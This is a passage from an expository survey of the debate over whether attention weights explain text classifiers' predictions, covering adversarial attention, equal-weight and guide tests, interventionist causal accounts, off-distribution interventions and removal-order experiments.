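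Another of their experiments seems to point the opposite way. They fixed the attention weights, trained the rest of the network around them, and checked whether the LSTM would move the informative states to positions with high weights. Agreement fell by 0.16 on IMDb and 0.71 on SST, which suggests that it did not. But they say the weights were forced to a constant. If that means every position had the same weight, the LSTM had no high-weight position to move the information to, and ranking positions by attention was arbitrary.

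Tutek and Šnajder tested the objection more directly by making redistribution harder and checking whether distant attention then changed the predictions more. They also trained the LSTM to guess randomly hidden words of the text, which encourages each hidden state to keep information about its own word. They then trained adversaries against these models and against ordinary ones. Apart from one outlying result on Diabetes, reaching the same JSD changed the predictions more when the base model had been trained with the extra task. This would be expected if adversaries normally succeed by moving information around, although the mixing of context in ordinary models offers a simpler explanation.

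In those ordinary models, most hidden states were nearly enough to produce the prediction on their own. When Tutek and Šnajder fed single hidden states to the output layer, the average probability was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on the world-or-business news articles. An adversary hardly has to change anything in such a model, because the prediction is already available at most positions. Wen and colleagues' adversary also succeeded most on the news articles, with a JSD of 0.664 and a TVD of only 0.009.

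An adversary that redistributes information across its hidden states is still a useful counterexample, because it classifies accurately and its heatmap would mislead anyone who read it as a list of important words. The mistake, however, is in treating the weight on a hidden state as weight on the word at that position, and the adversary's success doesn't show that the base model has moved its information in the same way.

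### Copied mistakes and missing tasks

Tutek and Šnajder found it hard to draw conclusions from trained adversaries. Their first complaint is that the adversary learns to match the base model's predictions instead of the correct answers, so it has to repeat the base model's mistakes. They think this greatly narrows its options by pushing it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention.

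The control runs are consistent with this. With λ = 0, Wiegreffe and Pinter's second models were not trained to attend like the base model, yet their average JSD from it was between 0.04 and 0.10. If copying mistakes does have this effect, the experiment underestimates how freely attention can vary among accurate models, which makes the adversaries' success more striking. Training on the correct answers would remove the bias but also change the question, since the exclusivity requirement concerns different explanations of the same output.

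They also object that a high JSD can't distinguish a misleading explanation from another good one. If a review calls a film both "tedious" and "a waste", an adversary that attends to "tedious" instead of "waste" gets the same JSD as one that attends to "was". Telling them apart requires someone to mark the words that support the verdict, and most of these datasets don't have those annotations. The objection limits what JSD can show about deception, but it doesn't undermine the finding that two models can agree on the verdict and produce very different heatmaps.

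The method's success also seems to depend on the task. Wen and colleagues' successful adversaries, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, all sort texts into two classes. Wen and colleagues also tried the method on the bAbI questions and the SNLI sentence pairs, and report that it did not produce distant attention there, possibly because an adversary for these tasks has to match the probabilities of several possible answers, which leaves its attention less freedom, and because only one to three statements in each bAbI story determine the answer. They give no figures for these attempts, and a failed training run doesn't prove that no adversary exists.

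## Do learned weights carry information that replacements lack?

A trained adversary can match the base model's predictions with different attention weights, but those weights may be less informative than the learned ones. In one further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the network's attention weights instead of letting it learn them. In another, they gave one network's attention weights to a simpler network and measured how much they improved its performance.

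### How well do equal weights do?

The baseline is the LSTM classifier retrained with equal weights, so each position in a text of T words has weight 1/T. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
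| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| World or business (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On AG News, the difference is about 15 of the 3,800 test articles. This baseline led Wiegreffe and Pinter to leave out the two news datasets.

Replacing the learned attention weights reveals little when the task uses these news articles. Most of the hidden states are nearly enough for the prediction on their own, so almost any weights give the same prediction. The result is not evidence about attention in tasks where the weights matter.

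However, a network trained with equal attention weights is a different model, because its LSTM has adapted to them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared training with equal weights to imposing them after training. On IMDb, a network trained with equal weights was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one that learned its weights. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On AG News, the losses were 0.1 and 0.7 points.

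Classifying film reviews hardly requires attention, but a model trained with attention does use it. Some of the 6.3-point drop may occur because the output layer received averages unlike those it saw in training. Shuffling the learned weights lowered the score by a similar 5.1 points. This is compatible with the small median changes that Jain and Wallace found, since a drop of that size requires the predicted label to change for only a minority of reviews.

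The losses were far greater in tasks with two texts. On the SNLI sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9% even with retraining, which is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Vashishth and colleagues infer that attention is crucial in such tasks and that its weights are more interpretable there. But in their network, the classifier receives only an average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects that average only through the weights, so with equal weights the classifier gets no information about the second sentence.

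In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used an LSTM network that averages each sentence separately and passes both averages to the classifier. Equal weights lowered its SNLI accuracy only from 80.7% to 80.4%. A large drop can therefore come from how the network connects its parts, whether or not the weights pick out important words. Neely and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a small drop, because a network may solve the task in another way without attention.

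### Giving the weights to a simpler network

The second test measures whether a set of weights is useful to a network that can't combine information across words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a single trained layer that processes each word by itself, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. They trained the network with a fixed attention distribution, called the guide, imposed on each text, and used the same kind of guide to set the weights for the test texts.

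They compared equal weights, the base LSTM's weights, a trained adversary's weights and weights that the simple network learned itself. The last row of the F1 table gives the score for calling every text positive, which follows from the share of positive texts in each test set.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Self-learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
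| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Always "positive" | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

The simple network did better on every dataset with the base LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb, using the LSTM's weights, it matched the full LSTM classifier's score of 0.902. With those weights, it also outperformed the LSTM with equal weights on all four datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention module matters more here than how the network processes words.

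The adversary's weights were nearly useless on IMDb and worse than useless on SST, but on the anaemia summaries they did as well as the base LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the data. Most of these summaries are positive, and positive summaries tend to contain a few telling words, which makes the learned weights hard to replace. With the same setting for all four adversaries (λ = 0.001), the anaemia adversary therefore stayed closer to its base model, with an average JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 for the others. This small difference in distance probably doesn't fully explain such a large difference in usefulness.

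### What kind of information do the weights carry?

Learned weights may mark words that are informative by themselves. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* how ordinary training could produce such weights. Early in training, the weights are nearly equal, and the network learns which words tend to occur with each label. Attention then shifts towards those words because giving them more weight reduces the error.

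To test this, they trained one network with equal attention weights throughout and calculated, for each position, the probability it would give the correct label using only that position's hidden state. They then found the position with the largest attention weight in an ordinarily trained network. On IMDb, this position ranked in the top 5% by that probability in 53% of reviews, compared with about 5% by chance. On SST, the figure was only 20%, compared with 8% by chance. Many of the positions that get the most learned attention therefore also rank highly in a network that never learned attention, at least in long reviews.

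The weights can also carry less welcome information, such as the sentiment of the whole text. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, point out that a network could attend to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers could then classify the text from the pattern of weights, whatever the words were. In an experiment on IMDb, they restricted attention to the first five words of each review and four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", added to every review. The module computing the weights still received the whole review. It gave 68% of the weight to "A" in positive reviews and over 93% to the other three tokens in negative ones.

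A milder form of this leak can occur in the guide test. Suppose the simple network rates "superb" at 3 and "slow" at −3, and two reviews contain both words. If the LSTM classifies the first review as positive and gives the words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guided network's score is 2.4. If it classifies the second as negative and reverses the weights, the score is −2.4. The simple network's own attention module could not reverse the weights, because it must keep the same ratio between the two words in every review. Part of the guide's advantage may therefore come from information about context that the LSTM's weights carry. The leak could also have helped the anaemia adversary, whose weights might reveal its prediction even when they fall on unusual words.

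### Are the weights a primitive after all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from the guide test that the learned weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". This is hard to reconcile with their argument that an attention distribution is not a primitive. Like Jain and Wallace's swap, the guide test separates the weights from the parameters that compute them, so it measures something only if detached weights keep some meaning. If they do, a critic can't dismiss substitute weights merely because they are detached.

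The two claims are compatible if attention weights get their information from the parameters that compute them. Learned weights would then keep that information after being separated from those parameters, just as a written temperature reading is still a record after the thermometer breaks. Jain and Wallace's substitutes would lack it because they don't come from a module fitted to the task. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't try those substitutes as guides, so how the substitutes would have performed is a guess.

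This reconciliation requires giving up the stronger version of "not a primitive", on which detached weights lose their meaning. It also leaves open Jain and Wallace's question of whether the model's predictions depend on the weights, since weights can carry accurate information that the model doesn't use.

### Information about the task and reasons for an output

Attention weights can carry a lot of information about a task without explaining any model's output. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) took a transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of images and copied its attention weights into a new network, which had to learn everything else from scratch to classify images. The new network's accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 83.0% without the copied weights and 85.7% when they reused and adjusted all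 the original parameters. The weights were useful for classification, but the network that computed them had never classified an image, so it had no classification for them to explain.

Human highlighting shows the same for text. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on 600 film reviews labelled by people. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% when they also trained its attention to follow the passages people had marked as reasons for the labels. Those passages carry much information about film reviews but none about how some other classifier reached its verdicts.

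A related weakness of the guide test is that it scores the simple network against the correct labels. If a model misclassifies a review because it relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful heatmap would highlight that word and make a bad guide. The test therefore favours weights that point to good evidence over weights that reveal the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (2022) still uses it as a test of faithfulness for networks that estimate the colour of a light source. A model passes if its weights improve a network without context and that network then outperforms the original architecture with equal weights. The LSTM's weights meet this condition on all four text datasets, but neither comparison involves the original model's own outputs.

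Later tests use the outputs of the model under study. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), Treviso and Martins pass selected words to a simple classifier, the "layperson". They measure how often it recovers the original model's answer, separately from how often it is correct. Pruthi and colleagues object that the choice of words can reveal the answer. In their test, a student network learns to predict a teacher network's answers and sees the explanations only during training. On IMDb, a BERT student trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations agreed with its BERT teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. When training included the teacher's top 10% of words by attention, the student agreed on 95.2%, more than with any of the six other methods they tried. Attention was also among the best methods for LSTM students, including one that had no attention module.

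This is better evidence that attention weights carry information about a particular model, and hiding them at test time removes the obvious way they could leak the teacher's answers. It still isn't decisive. The teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so a student can learn to imitate it largely by learning the task. Pruthi and colleagues also asked people to predict the teacher's answers on a set of reviews, half of which it had misclassified. People who had studied its attention were right 69% of the time, and those who had studied random highlights were right 75% of the time. With only 30 participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

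### Why the adversary's weights make poor guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter infer from the poor guidance the adversary's weights gave the simple network that those weights deprive the model of "some form of understanding it gained over the data". The adversaries' own scores don't fit this interpretation well. The adversary's weights guided the simple network worse than equal weights did on IMDb and SST, yet the adversary that supplied them scored 0.905 on IMDb, slightly more than the base model, and 0.815 on SST, against the base model's 0.831. Diabetes is the only dataset where the adversary was much less accurate than the base model, at 0.690 against 0.775, and there its weights were a better guide than equal ones.

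A more likely reason is that the adversary's weights fit its own hidden states, among which its LSTM may have redistributed the information. In an explanation of their work for AIhub, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves note that the vector at "movie" may come partly from "the" and "good". Suppose the adversary's LSTM has carried the content of "superb" in "superb but slow" one step to the right, and its weights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. For the adversary, the large weight falls on the content of "superb". In the simple network it falls on the word "but". If that network rates the three words at 3, 0 and −1, its score is

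0.05 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.10

With equal weights the score would be 0.67. Equal weights give every word some influence, whereas the adversary is trained to move weight to positions where the base model puts almost none. If the base model favours words that are informative by themselves, the adversary will tend to put little weight on the words that a network without context needs.

In vision transformers, good attention weights can fail in an unsuitable network. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, transferred attention from 20 trained models to a standard design, either by copying the attention parameters or training the new network to match the attention weights. Attention from seven model families helped, but attention from the other four made the new network worse than one trained from scratch, by up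 to 5.1 percentage points.

The failures disappeared when Qin and colleagues gave the new network the components it lacked from the original models, such as extra scaling parameters, with random starting values. These components lowered accuracy without the transferred attention, so they evidently helped by making that attention usable. How well a model's attention located objects in the images did not predict whether the transfer would work. These transfers were between different transformer designs, whereas the guide test makes a more drastic change by removing the LSTM altogether.

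By the same reasoning, the success of the base LSTM's weights is more informative than the failure of the adversary's. The base weights were also computed from hidden states that mix context, yet they worked when applied to single words, so much of the weight must have fallen on or near words that are useful by themselves. To test whether the adversary's weights are bad or were just applied to the wrong representations, one could impose the base model's weights on the adversary's hidden states and retrain only the output layer. If the base weights also did badly there, a mismatch between weights and representations would be enough to explain why the adversary's weights were a poor guide.

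## When is changing one part of a network a fair test of an explanation?

Researchers in this debate have shuffled attention weights, retrained whole networks and given one network's weights to another. Critics of each experiment say it changed the wrong thing. To judge these criticisms, we need an account of which changes can provide evidence for or against an explanation. Philosophers of science have developed such an account, called interventionism.

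### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal explanation must help us answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", a phrase that Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) quote in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. If attention to the word "waste" explains a model's verdict, we should be able to work out what the verdict would have been if the attention had been on other words.

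Observing a system is often not enough to answer such a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the reading and the chance of a storm, so low readings go with storms. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the weather stays the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" in front of a value that someone sets, to distinguish it from one that someone merely observes:

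P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

Moving the needle gives a clear answer because it cuts the needle off from the air pressure.

Pearl describes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. The 2019 text classifier already has this form:

h = LSTM(x),  α = A(h),  c = Σₜ αₜhₜ,  ŷ = σ(θ · c)

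Setting the attention weights by hand replaces α = A(h) with α = α̃ and keeps the other three equations, so the weights are no longer computed by A. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to this separation when they argue that attention is not a primitive. On the interventionist account, every intervention separates a variable from what normally determines it, so the separation cannot by itself invalidate the test.

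A change can still fail to be an intervention for other reasons. Woodward lists four conditions for an intervention on X that tests its effect on Y:

1. The intervention alone determines the value of X.
2. It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they received a pill, whatever was in it.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
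4. The other causes of Y keep their values, except for those that lie between X and Y.

For any one text, Jain and Wallace's random shuffles meet these conditions. They randomly reorder only the attention weights, leaving the hidden states and output layer unchanged.

The search for substitute weights does not clearly meet the third condition, because the optimiser uses the hidden states and the output layer, which also affect the output, to pick weights that keep the output the same. Each substitute still correctly shows what the output would be with those weights, since the hidden states didn't change. But together, substitutes picked this way are a poor guide to how much the output depends on the weights.

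Some versions of interventionism also require that the intervention be possible, so one could again object that no attention module could have computed the substitute weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward accepts the claim anyway, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the pull alone changed. For a network, we can work out the effect of changing only the weights by running the remaining equations with the new ones.

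### Can anyone change attention surgically?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten use the same account but reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that it applies to Jain and Wallace's experiment and to a similar one in which researchers set attention weights to zero. But they argue that neither experiment makes a surgical change, one that affects only its target and what follows from it. They conclude that attention weights alone can't causally explain a model's behaviour, and call the seemingly causal stories people draw from them "causal fake news".

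Their main reason is that attention is only one part of a larger system and receives the results of many earlier calculations. A surgical change must hold everything else constant, and they say these experiments hold only some variables constant.

In Jain and Wallace's swap, however, the embeddings, the hidden states and all the parameters keep their values. Only the weighted average c and the output can change, and both are downstream of the attention weights. Woodward's fourth condition allows this, since an intervention that could not affect anything downstream would be useless. Grimsley and colleagues do not name any hidden state or parameter that the swap disturbs.

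They also draw a small network in which a variable D can affect another variable, H, only through other variables. They correctly point out that if we hold all of those constant, changing D cannot change H. But Woodward requires holding them constant only when testing whether D is a direct cause of H. To find the total effect of D, we let the variables in between respond. Otherwise no trial could show that a painkiller works, because the drug has to pass through the blood. Attention weights affect the output through c, so holding c constant would show only that they have no other route.

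Grimsley and colleagues add that the output doesn't change smoothly with the weights, especially in classification. But Woodward's conditions don't require smoothness, and the classifier's probability does change smoothly with the weights, even though the predicted label jumps.

Their argument works better as a warning about what the experiment can explain. A reader of a heatmap usually wants to know about words, and changing the weight at "waste" is not the same as changing the word. They rightly say that the relation between words and weights is unstable, and swapping weights cannot reveal it. They also defend the substitute weights, noting that a surprising set of weights may still have a causal link to the output.

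Grimsley and colleagues think causal explanation is impossible here, so they recommend other kinds, such as mathematical explanation. For example, the layout of the bridges of Königsberg explains why nobody can cross each of them exactly once. Bibal and colleagues conclude from Grimsley and colleagues' argument that a causal evaluation of attention is "doomed to fail by design". That conclusion is too strong for the 2019 classifier, where the effect of the weights on the output is easy to isolate because only an average and an output layer come after them.

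### Three causal questions

Much of the dispute comes from using an experiment designed to answer one question to answer a different one. Researchers can ask at least three questions about attention and its effects, and each requires a different change to the network.

| Question | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What do the weights do, given these hidden states? | The weights | The hidden states and all parameters |
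| What does the input do through the weights? | The text from which the module computes the weights | The hidden states in the average and all parameters |
| What would a model trained otherwise do? | The training, and with it the parameters | The texts |

Jain and Wallace measure the effect of the attention weights by shuffling them or substituting others. This effect is F(h, α̃) − F(h, A(h)), where F is the classifier's output.

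One can measure the input's effect through the attention weights by running the network on an altered text, recording the new weights A(h′), and imposing them on the hidden states h of the original text. The effect is F(h, A(h′)) − F(h, A(h)). Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter isolated this effect. Jain and Wallace's gradients exclude it, and their leave-one-out test mixes it with the effect through the content route.

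Suppose someone replaces "superb" in "superb but slow" with "decent". The ratings of the three hidden states change from 3, 1 and −1 to 1, 1 and −1, and their attention scores change from 2, 0 and 1 to 0.5, 0 and 1. Combining the hidden states of either text with the weights of either text gives four probabilities of a positive review:

| | Weights from "superb" | Weights from "decent" |
|---|---|---|
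| Hidden states from "superb" | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Hidden states from "decent" | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The new word lowers the probability by 0.36 in total. The drop is 0.21 when the word acts only through the weights and 0.24 when it acts only through the content. These two drops add up to more than the total because the network multiplies weights by ratings, so the effect of one depends on the other.

The two routes can also work against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system in which a cause acts both directly and through an intermediate variable, and the two effects cancel exactly. Changing the cause then has no overall effect, even though it is still a direct cause. Similarly, a word could add praise while drawing attention away from stronger praise elsewhere. If the two effects cancelled, deleting the word would leave the output unchanged, and the word would look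 irrelevant.

Experiments with trained adversaries, equal attention weights or new random seeds all test what happens when a model is trained differently. They show whether a task needs attention and whether its predictions determine the attention weights, but not what the weights did in the original model. Bibal and colleagues take from Wiegreffe and Pinter the advice to retrain a model after changing its attention, but retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

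The two questions can have very different answers. In Meister and colleagues' experiment, distant attention made a frozen LSTM much less accurate on IMDb but did not harm a retrained one. The results are compatible because the first shows that the original model depended on its attention, while the second shows that another model can do without that particular attention.

### States the network never meets

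Even an edit that changes only the intended part of a network can put the network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. Because of this off-distribution problem, the network's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines tests that remove words from a text and measure the change in the model's confidence. An already well-known objection was that such tests can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, since removing those words changed its prediction. They argue that if the shortened text had been familiar to the model, "we would be talking about a different model".

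Their own objection is that the response can depend on things other than the training data. For example, a model might learn to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank marker that never appeared in this training. The model's answer for the marker can't come from the sentiment data, so it comes largely from the model's earlier state and its training settings. Every importance score depends on that accidental answer, although people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from the data.

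As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training. For every training text, the model also receives a copy with most words randomly removed and the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

Counterfactual Training also changed how good explanations looked. One test on SNLI sentence pairs used random search to find small sets of words that would preserve the model's confidence. With the best sets, ordinary BERT models were 1.5 points more confident than with the full text, while models with Counterfactual Training were 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push confidence to an extreme. Any search for weights that preserve an output may likewise succeed because the weights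 are unfamiliar to the model.

By 2025, researchers had turned from altering texts to altering internal states. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can mislead. It has three units that each stay at zero until their input is high enough. Two of them detect class A, and the third never activates on any natural input. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes to the internal state. This changes the answer to A for both examples of class B. But for one of them, only the third unit activates, so the answer comes from a mechanism the network never uses on natural inputs. When the experimenter moves the altered state back into the range of natural class A states, the effect disappears.

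In a second example, the altered state produces class A in one context and class C in another, although no natural input would have produced C in that second context. Testing only in the first context would miss this. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their changes move the state outside its natural range and repeat the changes in different contexts.

The 2019 classifier is largely safe from this kind of failure because it has no inactive unit after the attention weights for an unusual attention distribution to switch on. A network with many layers after the attention weights could contain far more hidden mechanisms.

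Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in language models and found that distance from natural states is a poor warning sign of an unfair test. They therefore devised a check based on what happens after the change. It reruns the network while keeping each later unit within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. If the decision depended on abnormal activity, much of it should disappear.

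The test's score can be read as the chance that it ranks a misleading success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 50%. The test scored 82% to 100% when the planted pathways pushed units outside their normal range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. The test also covers only units outside the attention heads, so it can't rule out a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

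How the change is chosen seems to matter more than whether one is made. In the four unmodified models, none of the successes from copying a whole state from another run failed this test. The suspicious successes in Qwen2.5-7B came almost entirely from optimised searches that had to avoid the main directions carrying the signal.

Penalising abnormal activity during a search can help. In GPT-2 with planted pathways that the test can detect, the penalty reduced the share of pronoun-task successes that came mostly through those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But a penalty can't make a search find a genuine mechanism that the search's own restrictions exclude. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mostly through the planted pathways.

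### Should training include the test?

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs included the model's familiarity with interventions in its definition of a faithful explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements. The first, "agreement", is that an explanation's scores predict the effects of a specified family of interventions to within a set tolerance. The second, "validity", is that those interventions belong to a "training-supported intervention family", which means that training exposed the model to such altered states or explicitly prepared it for them.

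Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked words, so masking a word to measure its importance puts the model into a kind of state that also occurs in training. They also allow changes to internal variables that represent concepts, as long as the values stay within the range observed or sampled in training.

Naming the permitted interventions in advance is a clear improvement, because readers then know which what-if questions the explanation can answer. But only some conclusions require the intervention to produce states like those the network reached in training. A network's response to an unfamiliar state shows what it does in that state, but may not show how it works on ordinary inputs.

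A strict reading of the requirement would exclude Jain and Wallace's shuffles, because their models weren't trained with shuffled attention weights. One could train a classifier on shuffled weights with the original labels, as Counterfactual Training does with missing words, but this would train the classifier to give the same answer whatever its attention weights were. If its predictions then survived shuffling, that would show that the training had worked, not whether an ordinary classifier depends on its attention. Hase and colleagues' remark about a different model therefore also applies to Counterfactual Training, their own remedy.

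### Removing weights in order of importance

Another way to deal with the side effects of a change is to test two rival explanations with the same kind of change and compare the results. Serrano and Smith did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), at about the same time as Jain and Wallace's work. They treated attention as a ranking of hidden states by importance and counted how many they had to remove, starting from the top, before the model changed its decision. If the ranking is good, removing only a few should change the decision.

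To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they again summed to 1. Without this rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero "in a way never encountered during training". Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten ratings. Some models applied attention to words, and others had a final layer that applied it to sentences. Some used a recurrent encoder (like an LSTM), some used a convolutional one, and some had no encoder.

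The first experiments removed one hidden state at a time. Removing the state with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two states had similar weights. Yet in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision for only 9% to 14% of texts, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence.

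They then removed hidden states one after another in four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by gradient multiplied by attention weight. The gradient measures how quickly the model's confidence in its decision rises with a given attention weight. Ordering by attention often took fewer removals than random order, but clearly more than the two orders that used gradients. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, ordering by gradient took fewer removals than ordering by attention for over half the texts. In all 16, the texts where it took fewer outnumbered those where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

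The arithmetic of removal explains much of this. In a two-class model, if position t has weight αₜ and rating rₜ, and the output score is z, removing it and rescaling the rest lowers the score by

αₜ(rₜ − z) / (1 − αₜ)

The effect depends on both the weight and the rating. Ranking positions by attention uses only αₜ, ranking them by gradient uses only rₜ, and ranking them by the product uses both. Serrano and Smith's models have more classes, but the same reasoning applies to the gap between the winning class and the others. This fits their finding that ranking by the product often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient.

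If three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and ratings of 0.1, 3 and −1, the score is their weighted average, 0.75, which is a positive verdict. Removing the first position raises the score to 1.40, because its rating was below average. Removing the second lowers the score to −0.21 and reverses the verdict. The weights accurately describe the average, but the position with the largest weight is not the one whose removal changes the score most.

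Context mixing also affected these results. Changing a model's decision took many more removals with a recurrent encoder than with a convolutional one, and the fewest with no encoder. In models without encoders, ranking by attention generally worked as well as ranking by the gradient, or better.

### How far does comparison cancel the damage?

If removing hidden states damages the model in the same way under every ranking, the damage can't explain why one ranking beats another. The objection that an altered network no longer works properly is therefore weaker against Serrano and Smith's design, which compares rankings, than against a swap with no comparison.

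But the damage differs slightly between rankings. After the same number of removals, the attention ranking has always removed the most weight, so the remaining weights grow the most. Removing positions that hold 90% of the attention multiplies the other weights by ten, and removing 99% multiplies them by a hundred. If this distortion changed decisions at random, it would tend to make the attention ranking look more effective than it is. The attention ranking still did worse, so this distortion doesn't undermine the main result.

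In models with attention over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed, and they infer that the highly weighted words were not the reason for the decision. But after so many removals, the output depends on words that the model had almost ignored, and their weights are now many times their normal size. These words may have acted as back-ups, so the result doesn't show that the highly weighted words had no effect.

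Rescaling also changes what the test measures, because removing one hidden state then gives the others more influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a geneticist could handle a similar problem. If a second gene takes over whenever the first stops working, the geneticist can hold the second gene inactive and then vary the first. Setting an attention weight to zero without rescaling would similarly keep the other weights fixed, but it would produce the shrunken average that Serrano and Smith wanted to avoid, which is less typical of what the network normally processes.

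The comparison with random order has a different weakness. A random position usually has little weight, so removing it hardly changes the average. A better control would remove random groups of positions with the same total weight as the top-ranked ones. Any remaining difference would come from which positions the model weighted most heavily.

The test also favors the gradient ranking, because that ranking measures how the decision responds to changes in attention weights, and the test changes those weights until the decision changes. The gradient ranking's better result shows that attention weights are not the best guide to when the decision will change, but they may still be informative.

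Hase and colleagues' results give a reason not to rely on comparison alone. On SNLI, they compared LIME with Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that nearly always lead to the same prediction. They kept only the words each method selected and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Anchors had the smaller loss in ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0), but LIME did in models trained on inputs with missing words, a method called Counterfactual Training (27.1 against 31.0). The ranking reversed even though both methods were tested with the same kind of removal each time. Some of the reversal may be genuine, since Counterfactual Training produces a model that makes its predictions differently.

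### What a fair test needs

These failures suggest six conditions for a test that changes part of a network:

1. The change must match the claim. Retraining a model can't show what the weights did in the original one, and changing a weight can't show what a word did through the encoder.
2. Everything that isn't downstream of the change must keep its value. Jain and Wallace's swap meets this condition. A trained adversary doesn't, because its hidden states change along with its attention.
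3. The experimenter should choose the new values without using the output they produce. Random shuffles pass. The search for substitutes fails, because it accepts only weights that preserve the prediction, and Liu and Chen's optimised searches often succeeded through planted pathways.
4. If the conclusion is about normal operation, there must be evidence that the later parts of the network still work normally. In Grant and colleagues' small network, the right answer came from a unit that no natural input activates. A check for this should itself be tested on known failures, since Liu and Chen's check missed most pathways whose units stayed within their usual range.
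5. The control must involve a change of the same kind and size. Removing a random sentence is a weak control for removing the one with the most attention.
6. The test must cover different kinds of input and report them separately. Shuffling the weights changed positive predictions on Diabetes far more than negative ones, and an average over both would have hidden the cases in which attention mattered.

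## How does the argument apply to current language models?

The 2019 classifier averages its hidden states once before classifying a text, whereas a current language model averages in every head of every layer. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe estimated that a version of Meta's model LLaMA with 40 layers of 40 heads computes about 160,000 attention distributions for a text of 100 tokens. By then they no longer thought attention was very useful for explaining single outputs, but still considered it important for understanding how transformers work.

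Producing a single heatmap requires combining the attention distributions, usually by averaging them over all heads and layers. A simpler approach for BERT was to use only the last layer's weights from the [CLS] token at the start of the text to the other tokens.

### Later layers can compensate

Within one head, the queries and keys determine the weights, which the head uses to average the values. This makes influence through the weights easier to distinguish from influence through the content than in the 2019 classifier, where the attention module scores the same vectors that the network averages.

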